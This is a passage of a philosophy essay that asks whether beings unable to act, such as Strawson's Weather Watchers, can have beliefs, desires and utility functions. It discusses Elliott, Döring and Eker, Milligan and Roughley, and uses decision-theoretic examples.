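Robo works as his designers intended. If some of his screws came loose, his behaviour might no longer fit any sensible beliefs, however his engineers varied the other compartment. Elliott borrows another idea from Lewis to deal with this. He identifies a state by the effect it has in a typical, well-functioning member of the same kind. On this view, a person believes that it will rain if she is in the state that best plays the role of that belief in typical people, even if it doesn't play that role in her.

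Lewis had applied the idea to pain in 1980. He imagined a madman whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and who doesn't want to be rid of it. Lewis thought the man could still be in pain, because he is in the state that makes other people groan and try to escape whatever is hurting them.

Beliefs also have effects other than guiding choices. David Christensen had objected that an athlete may play badly because she has little confidence, and that this has nothing to do with weighing costs and benefits. Elliott agrees that such effects are part of what makes a state a belief, but thinks that the connection with preference is more important. He illustrates this with three roles that have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a rule that a state must fill roles with a total weight of at least 4. The two lesser roles add up to only 3, so a state can't qualify without the main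 role, but the main role isn't enough by itself. He gives the connection with preference so much weight partly because we say that a child believes there is a werewolf in the closet if the child behaves as if there were one, even without any evidence of it.

The monk's beliefs can meet this standard even though they affect none of his preferences. They are the kind of state that affects ordinary people's preferences and would affect his if he wanted anything.

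### From beliefs to utilities

Elliott says that engineers could identify Robo's desires in the same way, by holding the des compartment fixed and varying his beliefs. He doesn't work this out in detail, but a simple case suggests Elliott is right. Suppose Robo values an apple at 1 and a banana at 0, and the engineers want to know whether he values a cherry at 0.4 or 0.7. They already know what his bel states mean, so they make him believe that a coin is fair. A bet that yields an apple on heads and a banana on tails is then worth 0.5 to him. If he prefers the bet to the cherry, the cherry is worth 0.4, and if he prefers the cherry, it is worth 0.7. To distinguish 0.6 from 0.7, they could make him believe that heads is 65 per cent likely.

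The method also gives the right answer for the Zen monk. Whatever beliefs we imagine him having, he ranks all bets equally, so his utility function is constant. The method can uncover beliefs he has no occasion to use, but it doesn't attribute hidden desires to him. It gives a different answer for Mira. If she came to believe that the banana was rotten, she would want the apple instead, and if she then heard that the apple was rotten too, she might want neither. These changes in her preferences would fit some utility functions and not others, even if nobody ever unlocked the door.

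The engineers can hold Robo's desires fixed because his designers gave him a compartment for them. A person may have no such compartment, and this difficulty is more serious for utilities than for beliefs. If utility only indicates where an option stands in a ranking, as Hausman says, there may be no state in Mira's brain that corresponds to the number 0.7. She might work out her preferences afresh whenever somebody asks, using whatever she believes at the time. Changing her beliefs might then also change her tastes, just as Martin's device changes the wire. Elliott accepts that no human being fits a decision theory exactly, and expects only that some states will fit well enough.

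Identifying a state by its usual role can also conflict with the dispositional account. Suppose one copy of the chess program has a fault that reverses its ranking of moves. If somebody connected a robot arm, it would play the worst move in every position, so on the dispositional account it prefers losing. But it assigns the same numbers to wins, draws and losses as every other copy, and in those copies the numbers lead to good moves. If we identify the numbers by that usual role, the faulty copy has the same utility function as the others, and the fault is only in how it ranks moves.

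The second judgement seems better here, because the fault explains the bad moves and someone could repair it without changing the numbers. But that judgement depends on other copies, or at least a design, to show what the numbers normally do. If the program were the only one of its kind and had arisen by accident, nobody could call the upside-down list a fault, and the best evidence of the program's preferences would be what it would do with an arm.

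## Can a being with no disposition to act have desires?

Mira would take the banana if somebody unlocked her door, and the chess program would advance a pawn if somebody plugged in an arm. In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined creatures that have desires but lack even this kind of disposition to act. His Weather Watchers are intelligent beings, rooted to the ground, that care deeply about the local weather. They have sensations, emotions, beliefs and desires, but they are "constitutionally incapable of any sort of behavior". Thoughts and images come to them, but they can't call up a thought on purpose. They know that they can't change the weather, but they may still hope for snow and be glad when it comes.

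Strawson meant the Weather Watchers, who have desires but no disposition to act, to refute the view that a desire is a disposition to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this view as the most widely held theory of desire. On this theory, Nora desires tea because she is disposed to get some, and her pleasant thoughts about tea are side effects. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes a similar account, which identifies a desire by how it works with belief to produce action rather than by any feeling. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, call the assumption that desire is essentially a motivational state the main dogma about desire. If Weather Watchers are possible, that assumption is false, and so is the dispositional account of preference.

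Strawson explains desire in terms of feeling instead of action. He holds that the only essential element in desire is wanting or liking something, and that wanting is internally related to pleasure and displeasure. A creature that is reliably pleased by snow and displeased by rain may need nothing more to count as wanting snow. Elsewhere in the book, Strawson reserves mental properties for beings capable of experience, though he calls this an intuition, not an argument. By that standard, a chess program that experiences nothing has no desires, even if the numbers it computes could guide a robotic arm well.

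### Hidden dispositions

In a chapter of *The Nature of Desire*, Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker defend the claim that anyone who desires something is disposed to do whatever she believes will help bring it about. They count mental acts as actions, as well as bodily ones, and they don't claim that a desire consists only of this disposition.

Timothy Schroeder offered a counterexample to the view that desire requires a disposition to act. Someone may want a committee to decide in his favour without his intervention, so there seems to be nothing he could do to get what he wants. Döring and Eker answer that he would take care not to interfere, and would ask a well-connected uncle not to make any phone calls.

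The Weather Watchers are harder to deal with, because they couldn't act even if they thought it would help. Döring and Eker imagine one called Wendy, who longs for snow and dislikes rain. They compare two claims about her:

1. If Wendy thought that imagining snow would help to bring it about, and could imagine things at will, she would imagine snow.
2. If Wendy thought that imagining rain would help to bring it about, and could imagine things at will, she would imagine rain.

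The first claim seems true and the second false. Döring and Eker conclude that Wendy has a disposition that can never show itself.

If Wendy is incapable of acting in any possible situation, both claims begin with an impossible supposition. Both are therefore trivially true on the standard theory of such conditionals, due to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. Döring and Eker have to reject the standard theory for these cases. They have some reason to, since "if 7 were even, it would be divisible by 2" seems true in a way that "if 7 were even, it would be a vegetable" does not.

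Whether Wendy has a hidden disposition depends on how we fill in the story. Suppose she lacks only muscles, and would pull a lever that makes snow if a surgeon gave her some. Then she is much like Mira, and Strawson is wrong to say that she has no disposition. If she also lacks the power to direct her own thoughts, the surgeon would have to give her that too. The reply still works if her existing attitude to snow would then guide her.

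Suppose that Wendy's attitude to snow consists only of hope, gladness and disappointment. The surgeon gives her muscles and the power to imagine things at will, and tells her what the lever does. She leaves it alone or pulls it at random, but is as delighted as ever when it snows. The first claim is then false, and she has no hidden disposition to seek snow. Elliott's proposal to identify a state by its usual effects in creatures of the same kind doesn't help, because no Weather Watcher has ever done anything. Döring and Eker could deny that this Wendy wants snow. But if their only reason were that she isn't disposed to seek it, they would be assuming what Strawson's case is meant to challenge.

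### Desires and wishes

Although Döring and Eker think Wendy has dispositions to act, they deny that she has desires. In their view, nobody can desire something while believing that nothing she could do would help bring it about. Someone can desire rain without knowing how to cause it, but not if she is sure that she can't. The Weather Watchers are sure that they can't bring anything about, so they only wish for things.

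This doesn't help with the Wendy who would leave the lever alone. Döring and Eker think that wishes, like desires, involve an inclination to act, so on their account she can't even wish for snow.

For the other versions of Wendy, calling her attitude a wish changes little. Someone in mourning may want the dead person back more than anything, while knowing that nothing can bring them back. If that is a wish, wishes can be stronger than most desires. People can also rank their wishes, as Hausman's hurricane example suggests. Whether Wendy has preferences doesn't depend on whether she thinks she can satisfy them.

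The distinction also makes desires come and go in strange ways. Döring and Eker hold that nobody can desire what she thinks is already the case. The blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19* objects that a desire would then vanish whenever someone thought it was satisfied, and reappear from nowhere if circumstances changed. The post compares this to thinking that a magnetic field disappears when the compass breaks. A similar objection applies to the rule about wishes. Wendy's wish for snow would become a desire if she began to wonder whether thinking about snow could cause it, and would become a wish again if she dismissed the idea, even though she longed for snow just as much throughout.

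The same post argues that nobody would have reason to ascribe desires to Weather Watchers, because we use desires to explain what agents do. But we also use them to explain what people feel. If a scanner could detect Wendy's disappointment whenever snow turned to rain, a longing for snow would explain it well.

### Whimsical desires

Human beings may also have some desires that they aren't disposed to act on. *Whimsical Desires* (Milligan 2007) lists several candidates, such as wanting to fly like a bird, wanting something to have happened in the past, and wanting the sun to shine on some remote future date. Milligan calls a desire whimsical if the person can do nothing to help satisfy it, sees no value in what she wants, and has no place for it in her idea of a good life.

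One might suspect that desires like these are only idle thoughts, so Milligan describes a man whose best friend has written a paper claiming that Torter, a strange substance on a distant planet, is H₂O. The man wants his friend to be right, and he understands what this would involve, so he wants Torter to be H₂O. He has no interest in Torter for its own sake, but he cares about his friend, and his desire has what Milligan calls a borrowed seriousness. Yet he can't affect what Torter is made of, and he needn't be disposed to do anything out of frustration, such as gaze sadly at the night sky.

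A defender of dispositions will say that the man would act if he believed it would help. Milligan warns that this defence can make the theory empty. If anything can trigger a disposition, then Milligan is disposed to create universes, because he would do so if he were transformed into a universe-creating deity.

Milligan therefore limits what may count as a trigger. Following Strawson, he excludes any change that turns a thing into an agent. Otherwise a pile of the right chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, because it would applaud if somebody assembled it into an opera lover. Milligan also excludes changes in a person's beliefs about what is desirable, or about which acts would bring it about. Without a limit like this, he says, Gandhi would have had a disposition to commit mass murder, triggered by coming to believe that murder was desirable.

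The example of Gandhi supports only part of this second limit. To become a murderer, he would have had to change his mind about what was worth doing. A man who would steal a wallet as soon as he learned which coat it was in needs only information, so it is natural to say that he is already disposed to steal. Milligan would say that the man is disposed only to acquire a disposition to steal. He reports that one critic, Michael Smith, treated this distinction as a quibble in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998). Milligan answers that it matters in ethics, because a person with wicked dispositions is corrupt, while one who might acquire them is at worst weak. The second description fits someone whom bad company might lead astray, but not the man looking for the wallet.

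So the friend in Milligan's story may have a disposition to act after all. If he learned that pressing a button would turn Torter into H₂O, he might press it. His belief would be very odd, but it wouldn't have to change what he cares about.

Milligan's warning is stronger against the reply about Wendy, because the trigger for Wendy's disposition includes gaining the power to act. If the surgeon gives her muscles and her existing attitude to snow determines how she uses them, she had the disposition before the operation. If the surgeon must also connect her liking for snow to seeking it, the operation creates the disposition, just as assembling the chemicals does.

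Defining desires by dispositions faces a further difficulty. Döring and Eker infer what Wendy would do from what they have said she longs for. This is reasonable if the aim is to show that desires bring dispositions with them, but it can't explain what her longing is, because we would have to know what she wants before we could say what she would do.

### Wanting without feeling

Strawson's tie between desire and feeling faces a challenge much like the one he raised against action. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that a disposition to act can't be the core of wanting. But if we can imagine creatures that want things without being moved to act, he asks, why can't we imagine creatures that want things without feeling pleasure or displeasure? He considers several ways to define wanting by feeling, and rejects them all:

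| Proposed definition of wanting something | Roughley's objection |
|---|---|
| Feeling discomfort at not having it | Someone deciding what to do on the first day of her holiday doesn't check herself for discomfort |
| Expecting it to bring pleasure | People want their children to do well after their own deaths, and a man may want a cold shower only for his health |
| Enjoying the thought of it | Someone may want to go to a concert that a friend recommended without imagining it, and people enjoy imagining things that would horrify them in reality |
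| Being disposed to feel pleasure if one believed or imagined that one had it | People would have to learn what they want by observing their own reactions, and such a disposition wouldn't move them to act |

Roughley also mentions the pain of wanting something and not getting it. This pain can't define wanting, because a person feels it only if she already wants the thing.

Strawson's view seems closest to the last row, and Roughley's objections to that row are weaker against a Weather Watcher than against a human being. Wendy's disposition to feel pleasure doesn't move her to act, but that is no objection in her case. She might also learn some of her wants by noticing how she reacts to the weather. But another of Roughley's examples does apply to her. Someone may feel a rush of warmth at the sight of a baby without wanting a baby or a longer look at this one. In the same way, a Weather Watcher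 might enjoy snow whenever it fell without wanting it beforehand. Enjoying snow is therefore not enough for wanting it, and Wendy's case is more convincing if she also hopes for snow.

Roughley, following the philosopher Anthony Kenny, proposes that to want something is to have an attitude one could express by saying "let it be the case". Action and pleasure are typical symptoms of this attitude, but neither is essential. He imagines Disaffected Weather Watchers, who have lost the ability to feel pleasure or displeasure. They still set standards for the weather and note when it meets those standards. They must be able to form beliefs, since otherwise they would have no idea of anything being the case. Roughley grants that we might not call their attitude "wanting" in everyday speech. But he points out that office cleaners who say they want to empty the bin needn't expect to enjoy it. They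 are following a standard they accepted with the job.

We know what the cleaners' standard favours, however, because they empty the bin. Suppose a Disaffected Weather Watcher thinks "yes" when it snows and "no" when it rains. These thoughts might express a standard in favour of snow, a standard against it, or a habit of sorting weather into two kinds. A chess program with no arm, designer or copies raised the same problem. Roughley could reply that the thought "let it snow" favours snow because of what it means. He would then need to explain how it came to mean this in a creature that neither seeks snow nor enjoys it. This is easier to explain for the original Wendy, who is glad when it snows and disappointed when it doesn't.

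### Three kinds of weather

Suppose, then, that Wendy does have desires. She likes snow best, then cloud, then rain. This ranking is complete and transitive, but it leaves many utility functions open. Here are three, with the expected utility that each gives to an even chance of snow or rain:

| Snow | Cloud | Rain | Even chance of snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
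| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

All three functions rank snow above cloud and cloud above rain. But the first ranks cloud above the gamble, the second ranks them equally, and the third ranks the gamble above cloud. Any other number between 0 and 1 for cloud would fit Wendy's ranking of the weather just as well. Knowing that she longs for snow, dislikes rain and feels neutral about cloud doesn't determine the number, because "neutral" could fall anywhere between the other two.

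If Wendy also ranks cloud above the gamble, cloud's utility must be more than 0.5. This excludes the second and third functions, but it could still be 0.51 or 0.99. As with Bangkok in the holiday example, only a gamble that she ranks equal to cloud can determine the exact number. If that gamble is a 70 per cent chance of snow and a 30 per cent chance of rain, cloud's utility is 0.7.

If a Disaffected Weather Watcher has the single standard "let it snow", and cloud and rain fail it equally, any utility function that fits must give snow one number and both cloud and rain the same lower number. But she has such a function only if she also ranks gambles by their chance of snow, and she might note which days meet her standard without having any view about chances.

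Wendy's rankings of gambles must also fit together, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms require. Suppose she ranks cloud equal to the 70 per cent chance of snow, and then compares

an even chance of cloud or rain: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35

a 40 per cent chance of snow, and otherwise rain: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

An agent who never acts might prefer snow to rain and rank cloud equal to a 70 per cent chance of snow, with rain otherwise. If she also ranks an even chance of cloud or rain above a 40 per cent chance of snow, with rain otherwise, she has no utility function over the three kinds of weather. By the independence axiom, she could replace the cloud in the even gamble with the 70 per cent chance of snow. She would then be ranking a 35 per cent chance of snow above a 40 per cent chance. Because she never acts, no trader could make her pay for the inconsistency, so she might go on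 ranking gambles this way for ever.

### Ranking gambles that nobody will take

A Weather Watcher never places a bet, but she lives with uncertain weather. She may see from the sky that snow and rain are equally likely, and wish it were certain to be cloudy instead. Jeffrey's theory suits her better than a theory about bets, because it describes preferences among propositions such as "it will snow".

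Wendy could count as ranking two forecasts because, when both come to mind, it strikes her that one is better. She can't direct her own thoughts, so she can't set out to compare the forecasts, but a judgement may occur to her as an image does. A utility function requires a ranking of infinitely many forecasts, and few will ever occur to her, so the rest of the ranking would have to consist in what she would judge if others came to mind. This is close to Gustafsson's view that a preference is a disposition to rank two options in one's mind. Wendy can have such dispositions without any disposition to act, as long as a judgement can simply happen to her.

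The intensity of her feelings is another possible basis. Suppose that her pleasure in the weather has a strength of 8 for snow, 5 for cloud and −2 for rain. If we rescale these numbers so that snow gets 1 and rain gets 0, cloud gets

(5 − (−2)) / (8 − (−2)) = 0.7

The intensities of Wendy's feelings give her a utility function only if she also ranks gambles by their average intensity, and her feelings towards snow, cloud and rain don't guarantee that she does. She might dislike uncertainty so much that she ranks cloud equal to a 90 per cent chance of snow. The utility of cloud would then be 0.9, although her feelings about each kind of weather would not have changed.

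We could instead say that a being who never acts ranks one weather forecast above another if the prospect pleases her more. This gives a ranking of gambles, though it may not be a consistent one. A slight risk of rain might spoil her pleasure in a day that was otherwise sure to be fine, but hardly bother her if the day was doubtful anyway. Her feelings could then follow the pattern that Allais found in people's choices, which no expected utility function fits.

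It is also unclear which feelings to measure. Wendy's delight when it snows, her pleasure in imagining snow and her distress when it fails to come could all have different strengths. Burdman (2025) argues that even a single desire's strength has several dimensions, including how long the desire persists and how often it recurs, and that none of these takes priority over the others. If Wendy longs for snow intensely but rarely, and for cloud mildly but every day, which desire counts as stronger depends on whether we measure intensity or frequency.

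There may be a way to choose between such measures for creatures that make decisions. In *Pleasure and Desire*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that valence, meaning how good or bad a prospect feels, directly enters human decisions, and that the urge to act matters only indirectly. One could therefore measure whichever feeling directly affects a person's decisions. Wendy never decides anything, so none of her feelings does this.

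Judgement and feeling can also disagree. Suppose Wendy judges that certain cloud is better than a 70 per cent chance of snow, but the chance of snow excites her more. She makes no choices that could show which she prefers, though Romeo's case shows that choices can mislead anyway. If preferences are comparisons that take in everything the agent considers relevant, as Hausman thinks, her judgement is a better candidate for her preference than her excitement is. Her excitement is still evidence that she wants snow at all and isn't just sorting forecasts.

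Wendy's judgements may be consistent but still too imprecise to give her a single utility function. She might judge cloud better than any forecast with less than a 65 per cent chance of snow and worse than any with more than a 75 per cent chance, and have no view about those in between. If she really has no view about them, rather than judging them exactly as good as cloud, only a family of utility functions could represent her, with values for cloud ranging from 0.65 to 0.75.
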